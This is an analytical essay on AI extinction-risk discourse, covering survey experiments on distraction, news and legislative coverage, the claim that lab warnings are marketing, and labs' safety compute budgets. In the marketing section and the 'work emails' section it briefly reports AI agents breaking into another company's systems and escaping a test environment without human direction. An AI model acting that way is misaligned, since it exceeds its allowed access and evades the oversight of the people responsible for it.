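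Evidence from US policy suggests that talk of extreme risk has not drawn attention away from AI's current harms. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses.

On the second premise, Swoboda and colleagues deny that attention is fixed. They cite growing or steady search interest in AI ethics and continued grants to organisations that work on it. This is good evidence that interest in present harms has not collapsed, but interest might have grown faster without talk of extreme risk. They concede that some distraction is possible. For example, somebody worried about bias might spend a budget on cleaning up training data, which somebody worried about extinction might consider useless.

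The critics' argument fails as a proof, then, but the version that Swoboda and colleagues attack is weaker than one the critics could make. It leaves out the simplest mechanism, which is that a regulator with ten staff who assigns six of them to biological weapons has four left for everything else. (One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 letter provoked much of the criticism. That has no bearing on the logic, but it may have some on the choice of target.)

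Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) recommends that policymakers and researchers, because their resources are limited, spend most of their time on more urgent problems and leave extreme risk for later. But its case depended on there being "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research, and that judgement is now out of date. If the danger is near, the six staff working on it are doing their job. Calling their work a distraction assumes that the danger is unlikely, which is what the two sides disagree about.

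### Five headlines

The most direct test of the claim is a set of three survey experiments reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 there and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples for gender and ideology, and nobody took part twice.

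Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each study into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across topics.

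Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first study asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question combined two things, so the second study asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third study asked all three questions.

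The table shows the changes in these ratings among people who read the existential headlines. The adjusted P-value is roughly the probability that a difference this large would arise by chance if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
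|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
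| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about extinction made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing it. Most of the changes for immediate risks were small increases, whereas distraction would have produced decreases. The exception is a drop of 0.42 in the second study, where people seemed to think present harms mattered less after reading about the end of humanity. That would be a natural contrast effect, and it only just misses the conventional threshold for statistical significance. But the drop disappeared in the third study, which was larger and had participants rate every statement instead of one picked at random.

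In all four groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact, perhaps because many of them didn't take the statements about catastrophe literally.

### From readers to institutions

In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that people who discuss distant dangers do not "automatically" become less alert to present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summed up the experiments more strongly, saying that Hoes had checked the distraction claim and it "simply is not true".

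Her caution is right because a participant can rate both bias and extinction an eight, but an editor has only one front page and a senator has only a few hours of hearings. The experiments could not detect this competition for space and time. They also tested only five headlines, while the critics complain about years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the ways people mistake AI for something human, takes the result as evidence against distraction in individuals. It leaves open whether talk of extreme risk affects institutions through agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

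The ratings are even less informative about company conduct. The immediate risks in the study included bias, misinformation and job losses, and the capability question was whether "AI will cause or be capable of causing" them, so the questionnaire itself framed these risks in terms of what AI can do. A participant could become more worried about job losses without becoming more curious about which company had decided what. Hoes and Gilardi did ask elsewhere in the surveys about a petition for responsible AI development and about support for AI policies, but their test of the distraction claim rests on the three ratings. Somebody could run a similar experiment and ask readers who was to blame, or which company decisions they wanted to know more about.

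Distraction would be easiest to trace in funding. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp note in a position paper for AlgorithmWatch that Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in the effective altruism movement, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. They think research on existential risk takes up so much of the funding for alignment that dangers such as emotional manipulation by chatbots are neglected. But they give no figures for research on present harms before or after this spending, and a donor who funds safety research instead of malaria nets takes no money from the study of bias. To show displacement, they would need to identify a funder or university department that moved money from present harms to existential risk.

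Their evidence about political staff has the same gap. Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. That is evidence of access, but they don't examine whether Heinrich then neglected anything. *Views on AI aren't binary* notes that researchers concerned with extreme risk sometimes dispute that the imbalance in resources exists.

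### What newspapers and legislators discussed

Extinction gets little space in news coverage of AI's harms, which suggests that it hasn't crowded out other subjects there. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that reported some negative impact of AI. Of these, 7.24% mentioned existential risk. Societal risks such as job losses and political deception appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks, including privacy and discrimination, in 32.9%. Environmental harm, one of the dangers Shoker thought people were neglecting, appeared in only 1.86%.

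These figures pool almost three years of articles, so they can't show whether other subjects received less coverage after the warnings of spring 2023. They also leave out many articles behind paywalls. Allaham and colleagues used a language model to sort the articles, and reported only the six categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases that human readers had identified. The categories they dropped included risks of structure and power, probably the closest to company conduct. So the largest count of AI risks in the news is not a reliable measure of how often reporters wrote about the power of the companies.

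Political leaning seems to explain some of the variation better than displacement does. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, compared American outlets by their politics. In covering the safety of AI systems, right-leaning outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning outlets wrote about unreliable products. Yet the right-leaning outlets also had the highest share of articles on discrimination and toxic content, 36.1% compared with 24.9% on the left, often because they thought chatbots were biased against conservatives. They wrote least about economic and environmental harm. Interest in extinction evidently doesn't prevent outlets from covering other complaints about AI, though it may displace some of them.

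The distraction claim is harder to apply to official reports from US states. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reviews all 18 reports that state AI committees had published. None of them discussed the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, which appears in 48% of the research literature used for comparison. Discrimination came up in 61% of the reports, but the concentration of power came up in only 16%, and competitive dynamics (the race between developers) in 5%, or one report. The committees paid almost no attention to the labs' conduct, and discussion of rogue AI can't have displaced it, because the reports contained no such discussion.

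The committees' reports covered the benefits of AI in more depth than its risks, and 11 of the 18 committees wanted to use it for economic growth. In New Jersey, 19 of the committee's 35 outside advisers came from industry.

Leach reached a similar conclusion about Congress. She analysed 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024. She found that industry witnesses put forward three ideas that senators took up, namely that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must build it to protect American values. In her account, these ideas obscured present harms such as discrimination and energy use. She was looking for industry influence and picked out representative passages without counting them, so another reader might have found a fourth idea.

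Extreme risk came up at the hearings. Sam Altman feared that his industry could "cause significant harm to the world", and Senator Richard Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. But Blumenthal also said that a pause in development would not happen, because "we right now have a gold rush". A senator who believes that has little reason to ask a company why it is building the technology, even if he fears it. On this evidence, the belief that AI development is inevitable does more to protect companies' decisions from questions than the fear of extinction does.

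Different people have led the debate elsewhere. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of articles in the Swedish debate, found that academics led it and politicians were less prominent. In Britain, politicians raise both kinds of danger, sometimes in one speech. Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) records a House of Lords debate that January in which Baroness Cass shared a colleague's concern about chatbots and children but was "even more worried" about superintelligence.

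The critics' best British example is a point the MP Anneliese Dodds made in the House of Commons in May 2026, reported by Westminster Brief. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models before release, but Dodds pointed out that this had not prevented Musk's chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. An institute preoccupied with catastrophe might well miss a harm like that. But Dodds also mentioned calls for mandatory vetting of models, so she was treating the failure as a reason to examine companies more closely. Official concern about extreme risk hasn't produced much regulation of that risk either. According to the House of Lords Library, the current British government and its predecessors have acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI, but the country still has no law specific to AI.

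### Tobacco and the AI Act

*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for AlgorithmWatch, begins with a meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, where the heads of several cigarette companies discussed evidence that smoking was harmful. They decided to ask for more evidence instead of attacking the findings directly, and "more research is needed" became the standard defence of industries under threat. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have found a different defence, which even the nuclear industry never tried. They draw attention away from current harm by pointing to a much larger harm in the future.

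In his account, policymakers used "AI risks" to mean proven problems until 2023. He says that American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 never listed the collapse of society among them. The open letters of spring 2023 came out while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months after that, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

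The first half of this sequence is partly right. In her State of the Union address of September 13, 2023, von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning, as ANSA (2023) reported, and called for a global panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change, with technology companies among its members. It is less certain that the language was new. The 2016 White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* mentioned the fear that superintelligent machines might wipe out humanity, and advised that it should have little influence on current policy. Government officials therefore already knew of the idea and had set it aside before taking it up again in 2023.

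The second half is much weaker. Mangin reports in *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative* that von der Leyen used the same speech to urge lawmakers to adopt the AI Act "as soon as possible". In remarks prepared for the Bletchley Park summit that November, she hoped governments would "learn from the past, and act fast". The European institutions agreed on the Act in December. The agreed text included duties for general-purpose models, the kind the labs build. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such duties. The law had become stricter for the labs during the months when talk of extinction was at its height.

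The Commission did later try to loosen the Act, but its main proposal to delay and simplify the rules came in November 2025, more than two years after the speech. Brookings noted that policymakers had already shifted their attention away from extreme risk at the Paris summit early that year. If fear of extinction had weakened the Act, the weakening would probably have come while that fear was strong.

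Ordinary lobbying explains the loosening at least as well. In June 2023 more than 150 executives, many from European companies such as Renault and Siemens, signed an open letter arguing that the draft Act would harm Europe's competitiveness. Most of their companies had never warned about extinction. That November, the French, German and Italian governments resisted binding rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect their own young AI companies.

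The tobacco comparison can't settle the matter, because both sides use it. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies have invented a new form of deflection, while Swoboda and colleagues infer from the same history that a company with something to hide would play down its dangers. Kayser-Bril's article includes a recent example of a company playing down danger. In a March 2026 trial over addictive design, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products. Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement, and Nick Clegg, while he was Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and that predictions about future AI were speculative. Evidently, a company can argue that talk of future risk distracts from current problems while disputing that its own products cause harm today.

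### When alarm leads to the companies

Talk of extreme risk may also draw attention to company conduct. Somebody who hears a company say that its product might kill everyone is likely to ask why the company is making it, as Senator Chris Murphy did after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Two months earlier, Fortune (2026) had quoted Berger, a London politician, who complained that leading companies were "racing towards superintelligence, despite acknowledging that it could pose an existential threat".

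*Views on AI aren't binary* gives a reason to expect that talk of extreme risk doesn't draw attention away from company conduct. Researchers who worry about extreme risk and those who worry about present harms agree that technology companies usually fail to take their responsibilities seriously. Both groups see competitive pressure as a cause of harm and support many of the same proposals for regulation. A legislator alarmed by either group will therefore hear similar criticisms of the companies.

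Two politicians are only anecdotal evidence, and alarm can have other effects. An anxious senator may decide that America must build the dangerous technology before China does, which was one of the fears in the *Nature* editorial. Alarm about extinction also leads people to ask about the decision to train a larger model, the security of the model and the speed of the race, but gives them no particular reason to ask what companies pay the workers who label their data, or whose books they copied. The distraction claim could still be true for pay and copying, which none of the studies described here measured.

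Some campaigners doubt that warnings about extinction are much use. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that these warnings have not produced sustained public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about their own death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for organisations that want the public to engage with AI, and they wrote before Coxon's post spread widely. But if they are right, warnings about extinction do little to mobilise the public or to distract it from company conduct.

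Politicians talked less about extreme risk in 2025, and this is the closest thing to a test of whether such talk distracts governments from company conduct. If it does, scrutiny of present harms and of the companies should have increased. Migineishvili and colleagues recount that in the United States, the Trump administration instead dismantled its predecessor's AI policies as barriers to innovation and proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Congress rejected. This is a crude test, because the change of president had many other effects. Still, politicians who stopped talking about extinction that year turned mostly to growth and competition, and the companies faced fewer rules than before.

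## Do the companies issue warnings because warnings pay?

Talk of extinction might work as advertising for the labs even if it doesn't shield them from scrutiny. This version of the claim that companies benefit from their warnings grew out of the term "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel, a Virginia Tech professor who studies technology and society, introduced in 2021. It means criticism that relies on sellers' exaggerations about a technology and helps spread them.

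*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that cannot do what its makers promise, cites US Senator Jeff Merkley's worry that emotion recognition software would help governments pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. Merkley assumed that the software works, which is what its sellers want people to believe. A law written to stop accurate spying on dissidents would not help a job applicant whom the same software had misjudged. The paper contrasts "wishful worries" like Merkley's with "actual agonies" like the applicant's.

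Vinsel used "criti-hype" to describe critics, most of whom had nothing to sell. UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* applied the word to an open letter warning about AI and to the newspapers that repeated the letter's claims. Other articles directed the charge at the companies. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* introduced Vinsel's idea with the remark that people predict ruin "when they're selling something". Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* used the line "The paranoia is the marketing" to explain Sam Altman's wording in a post that called the move to superintelligence perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in human history.

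Written out in full, the marketing argument has five steps:

1. A lab says that its technology may become able to kill everyone.
2. People conclude that the technology must be extraordinarily powerful.
3. Buyers expect something so powerful to do ordinary work well, and investors expect its owner to become very rich.
4. The lab therefore gains customers and capital.
5. The lab issues the warning in order to gain them.

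The first four steps describe an effect of the warnings, and the last describes the companies' motive for issuing them. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, and most of the confusion in this dispute comes from people who prove or disprove one and then assume they have done the same for the other.

The marketing argument has also changed from Vinsel's original point, which applies only where the sellers exaggerate. Newer versions can hold even if the danger is real. In 2021 it was easier to claim that the sellers were exaggerating than it was after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI development, reports that no human directed the individual steps of that attack.

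### Work emails and the end of the world

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, written for Fortune, Serazio (2026) argues that the warnings of Jacob Coxon and Dario Amodei help to sell AI, "intentional or not". Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, grants that the risks may be real, but says a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". If AI can wipe out civilization, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails". He thinks the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, because otherwise nobody could explain what all the capital is for.

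The argument that warnings pay is weakest where it infers that a powerful model is a useful one. A firm that buys an AI agent wants it to follow instructions. A model that can get out of its test environment and into another company's systems is powerful, but that ability also gives the firm's head of security a good reason to reject it.

In his own research, Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. The advertisements he describes promote AI for organising book clubs, writing children's fan letters and handling eulogies. So when companies pay to reach the public, they present AI as helpful and harmless. They may aim the frightening version at investors and business customers instead, but Serazio offers no evidence that either group buys more after hearing it.

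Public alarm also has drawbacks for a company. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% of US adults held that view and 8% thought development was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The poll can't show how much of this opinion comes from the labs' warnings, and many of those polled were worried about jobs. But executives who wanted only to sell AI would have little reason to encourage such alarm.

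The case is more plausible for investors, because they pay for future results that nobody can check yet. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes hype as promising too much about the future. In its account, hype thrives on uncertainty, creates an illusion of certainty, is often championed by a charismatic leader, and drives investment. A chief executive who predicts a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" fits that description well. But a lab can get the same benefit from optimistic predictions. Amodei's long 2024 essay on how much AI could improve the world makes the technology sound just as powerful without making it sound frightening. Anyone who thinks warnings are a sales technique has to explain why a company would choose them over promises.

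### Seventeen days

The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* makes the most specific allegation. It calls Amodei's January essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", a "pitch deck", the slides a start-up shows to investors. On this reading, the claim that AI is the most consequential technology in history warns the public but also excites investors, Anthropic's claim to be the responsible company sets it apart from its competitors, and the threat from China makes the next investment feel patriotic.

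Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation seventeen days after the essay appeared. The New Republic calls this "not coincidental", but it doesn't name any investor whom the essay persuaded or give dates for the negotiations.

The timing proves very little, partly because Anthropic regularly issues such warnings, as The New Republic itself points out. If a company publishes a prominent warning every month, a funding round announced on a random day will more likely than not fall within 17 days after one. Investors also don't usually decide to commit $30 billion in two weeks. They first examine the accounts and negotiate the price, and if they settled the terms before reading the essay, it can't have changed them.

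Several kinds of evidence could settle the matter.

| Evidence | Result that would support the marketing argument | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the negotiations | Investors offered more after the essay appeared | Investors had already agreed the amount and the price |
| Investors' own memos | They treat the warnings as proof of a valuable product | They rely on revenue and list the dangers as a liability |
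| Comparison between companies | Labs that warn raise more than equally capable labs that don't | Warnings make no difference to the amount raised |
| Anthropic's internal messages | Staff timed or worded the essay to help the fundraising | Staff wrote the essay without regard to it |

Only the internal messages would provide much evidence of motive. Even if investors' memos proved that the essay was worth billions to Anthropic, Amodei might have written it entirely because he was worried. Outsiders can't read the memos or the messages, but they can begin to compare companies.

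### Companies that play the danger down

The best-known reply to the marketing argument is *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 15, 2026) by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander considers three supposed motives for the warnings: promoting the product, distracting people from present harms, and regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to its own benefit. He rejects all three as "clearly false", arguing that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the leaders who give these warnings gave them before they had companies, and that the plots, if they existed, would be "incredibly dumb".

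What leaders of the largest technology companies have said supports his view that such plots would be foolish. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies at the end of 2024 were technology firms, and AI had helped to make several of them richer. If warnings about extinction attracted capital, we would expect their leaders to have issued them. Elon Musk did, but most of the others dismissed or avoided the idea. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AI that rivals humans in every area. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the fear of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told a New Yorker writer that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". His company makes most of the chips used to train large models, and its value grew about eightfold in two years.

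There were some exceptions. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on television that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology. But these exceptions don't suggest that the industry has found that fear helps sell its products.

Mark Zuckerberg seems to have thought that warnings about AI would hurt his business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers "getting the impression that companies like Facebook would do the world harm" with their push into AI. In public, Zuckerberg called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid.

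The remarks from Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are good evidence that the technology industry as a whole does not use warnings as a strategy, but weaker evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI. All three companies had large profits from other products when their leaders made these remarks, and they had more to lose from new rules than to gain from a dramatic story. A young lab that loses money has to convince investors that it will be valuable later, so Anthropic and OpenAI might be unusual in gaining from warnings.

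### What researchers outside the labs think

If the labs had invented the danger to sell their products, people with nothing to sell should be less worried. But Alexander cites a survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at the main AI conferences, most of them academics without ties to any company. Over half put the chance that AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

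The figures come from the 2024 round of a survey that the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016, the latest so far. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the earlier rounds. The largest of these, in 2023, had 2,778 respondents. The wording covers both extinction and a future in which humans survive but permanently lose control of their affairs.

Small differences in wording change the answers. In 2023 the survey put three versions of the question to randomly chosen groups. In the plainest version, researchers gave the probability that future AI advances would cause extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, so half of them gave that figure or less, and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the question and both results. One of the other versions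 had a median of 10%. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of such an outcome. Alexander doesn't say which version his "over half" comes from, so the rise since 2023 may be smaller than it looks.

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 15% of the about 20,000 researchers invited in 2023 responded, which could bias the results if worried people were more likely to answer. The organisers tried to prevent this by paying participants and describing the subject only as the future of AI progress. Among researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was also 5%. A self-selected group can give very different answers. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question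 before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%.

AI Impacts sees little reason to think the survey's numbers are highly reliable forecasts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, found that many AI experts have had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. A researcher who makes image recognition more accurate may have no special insight into whether machines will disempower humanity. But the larger survey is still useful here because it clearly shows that the fear exists among people who don't profit from the labs' warnings.

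Alexander's claim that the outsiders are "just as" concerned goes slightly beyond this evidence, which doesn't compare them with people in the companies. AI Impacts checked industry and academia separately in 2023 and found a median of at least 5% in both. That suggests no great gap, but the survey doesn't isolate the executives who issue the warnings.

The 352 respondents to the 2016 round gave the same median probability of an extremely bad outcome as the researchers surveyed in 2023. They answered six years before the release of ChatGPT, when OpenAI had no product to advertise and Anthropic did not exist. This suggests an answer to another reply a critic could make, that academics got their fear from the companies because everybody in the field reads the same news.

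A smaller test comes from the three computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton both warn about catastrophe. Alexander writes that neither had ties to a major AI company, which is true of Hinton only since he left Google in 2023. The third, Yann LeCun, has the most to sell, since he runs an AI company worth $3 billion, and he says he isn't worried.

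Researchers have since gone from voicing concern to demanding limits on the labs. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned said they would slow or stop the development of the most advanced models.

### People who gave up money

Executives lose little by issuing warnings, so critics reasonably discount them. A warning is better evidence of sincerity when the person who gives it loses something by doing so. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo now puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Similarly, Coxon left Anthropic before his shares there vested.

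Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found an AI safety nonprofit. He once put the chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level at 50%. In September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

These three are good evidence that people who know the labs well can believe the warnings, but they can't vouch for the executives they left behind. Coxon did try to. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", while he hears the same people express fear. If he is right, they understate their fear in public, whereas if the warnings were marketing, we would expect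 them to exaggerate it. One former employee's impression is weak evidence, but some of his colleagues have since been blunter. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported that Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high".

The motives of people who still work at a lab and own its shares are harder to judge, because they would gain if alarm raised the company's value and lose if it led to a halt. The letter that more than 1,100 of them signed in July 2026 is easier to interpret. Hsiao (2026), in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*, describes their request as an international framework able to slow development deliberately if the risks outpace human oversight. Such a framework would let governments limit the signatories' own employers,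 so the request would be unusual as marketing.

### What the founders said earlier

Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence before he had anything to sell. Alexander links to a 62-page record of a conversation from October 2013, in which Amodei debated strategy with a group that included Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about AI. OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist yet, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, he said on the podcast *80,000 Hours* that OpenAI's safety team so far consisted of himself and Christiano. He feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and he hoped that they would cooperate. His essays of September and November 2026 express much the same fear and hope.

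This largely rules out the idea that Amodei made up the danger for Anthropic's benefit. It doesn't show why he publishes a particular essay when he does, or why he includes some things and leaves others out. Even if he has held the belief for years, he could still make those choices partly because they help Anthropic.

Alexander also quotes a New Yorker account of how this belief conflicted with commercial pressure inside OpenAI. Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who presented executives with a plan to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race by building a coalition of labs. As Hedley remembers it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" The story favours Amodei, as Alexander intends, but it also shows that people in the same company can have different motives. Those who worry about the risks may write the warnings while their colleagues decide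 how to use them.

Altman's record is more mixed. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A few months later he joked that AI would most likely end the world, but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". By November 2023, with ChatGPT a huge success, he thought humanity would not go extinct and things were "going to be great". His September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" doesn't mention extinction, and the only drawback he specifies is disruption to jobs. Two years later he joined the call for a slowdown.

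Altman toned down his warnings while his company was raising more money than ever, which is odd if warnings bring in money. A cynic could argue that warnings helped a new nonprofit attract idealistic donors and researchers in 2015, but that by 2024 it was a large company that feared regulation and so preferred to be reassuring. Altman may also have simply changed his mind as he watched the technology develop. His public statements fit all of these explanations, so they are weak evidence for any one of them.

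### Sincere warnings that pay

In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) concludes that people should believe Amodei, Altman and Musk when they claim to be altruistic, "even though obvious selfish motives also happen to align with their plans". Cowen draws on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose about the three men's rivalry. He writes that each of them believes that the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI and that the world would be best served if his own company won.

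Cowen means this as a defence, but it should worry anyone who objects to the race. An executive who sincerely thinks that only his company can be trusted has a strong reason to build faster. Three such executives will race one another even if none of them cares about money. They would also carry on after the race became unprofitable, when a cynic might stop. Proving that executives are sincere therefore answers the accusation of fraud but not the complaint about their conduct.

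The New Republic doubts Amodei's sincerity. It argues that the remedies he proposed in January, such as transparency laws, more research and progressive taxes, were too modest for someone who thinks civilization may be in danger within a year or two. That objection was fair at the time, and his call in September for a slowdown has partly answered it. But the essay also says that even if the people building AI wanted to stop, "the system cannot allow it", because staff would defect, investors would sue and China would continue. That passage ignores companies' own decisions as completely as any warning about the technology's power does, although the essay later objects to letting "inevitability" replace politics.

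A sincere warning can also work as marketing. Even if Amodei was thinking only of the public when he described AI as a country of geniuses, an investor may have read the description as a reason to buy. He can also be completely honest about biological weapons without explaining why Anthropic released its model instead of holding it back. Critics can therefore show that the labs' language hides their decisions without proving bad faith. They weaken their case when they try to prove it, because the evidence on motive is mostly against them.

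A selfish motive also doesn't make a warning false. A locksmith who tells people about burglaries in their street hopes to sell locks, but they should still check the police figures. Similarly, someone who decides that an AI warning is an advertisement still has to find out what the model can do and who chose to release it. Some of the labs' fiercest critics have made a similar point to their own side. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* accepts that there is plenty of hype, but argues that it is "dangerously inadequate" to treat AI as a con and the talk of doom as advertising while an AI job crisis is unfolding.

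Motive matters more when the evidence is private. Anyone can judge the arguments about superintelligence without trusting Amodei, but few people outside Anthropic could check its 2025 measurements of how much its models might help someone build a biological weapon. Hinton and the 1,580 researchers can't vouch for tests they haven't seen. A company that wants people to believe such a warning can do more by letting outsiders repeat the tests than by proving that its chief executive has been worried since 2013.

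## How much do AI companies spend on safety, in people and computing power?

Outsiders can't observe an executive's motives, but they could in principle count a lab's safety staff and measure the compute those people use. Critics look at both because the lab controls them, whereas it can't choose how dangerous superintelligence would be. At OpenAI, for example, managers decide every quarter how many chips the people working on that danger will have. If a lab calls the danger extreme and puts very little into reducing it, either its warning is overstated or its safety budget is too small.

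Amodei wrote on September 12, 2026 that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks. Five days later, Anthropic reported that safety research had used about 6% of the compute that went into its AI research and development in one week of July. Three years earlier, OpenAI had promised 20%. The two percentages measure such different things that a lab could keep OpenAI's promise and still use less compute for safety than a lab reporting 6%.

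### OpenAI's promise

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to control AI more intelligent than all of humanity. OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years.

The words "to date" limit the promise to compute that OpenAI had already secured by July 2023, however much it bought later. That limit was easy to miss, and the South China Morning Post's headline referred to a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. According to a source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn's (2024) investigation for Fortune, nobody ever told the team itself whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

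Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20% under any of these interpretations. It received far less in the company's quarterly compute budget. OpenAI's researchers could also ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but the team's more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of compute.

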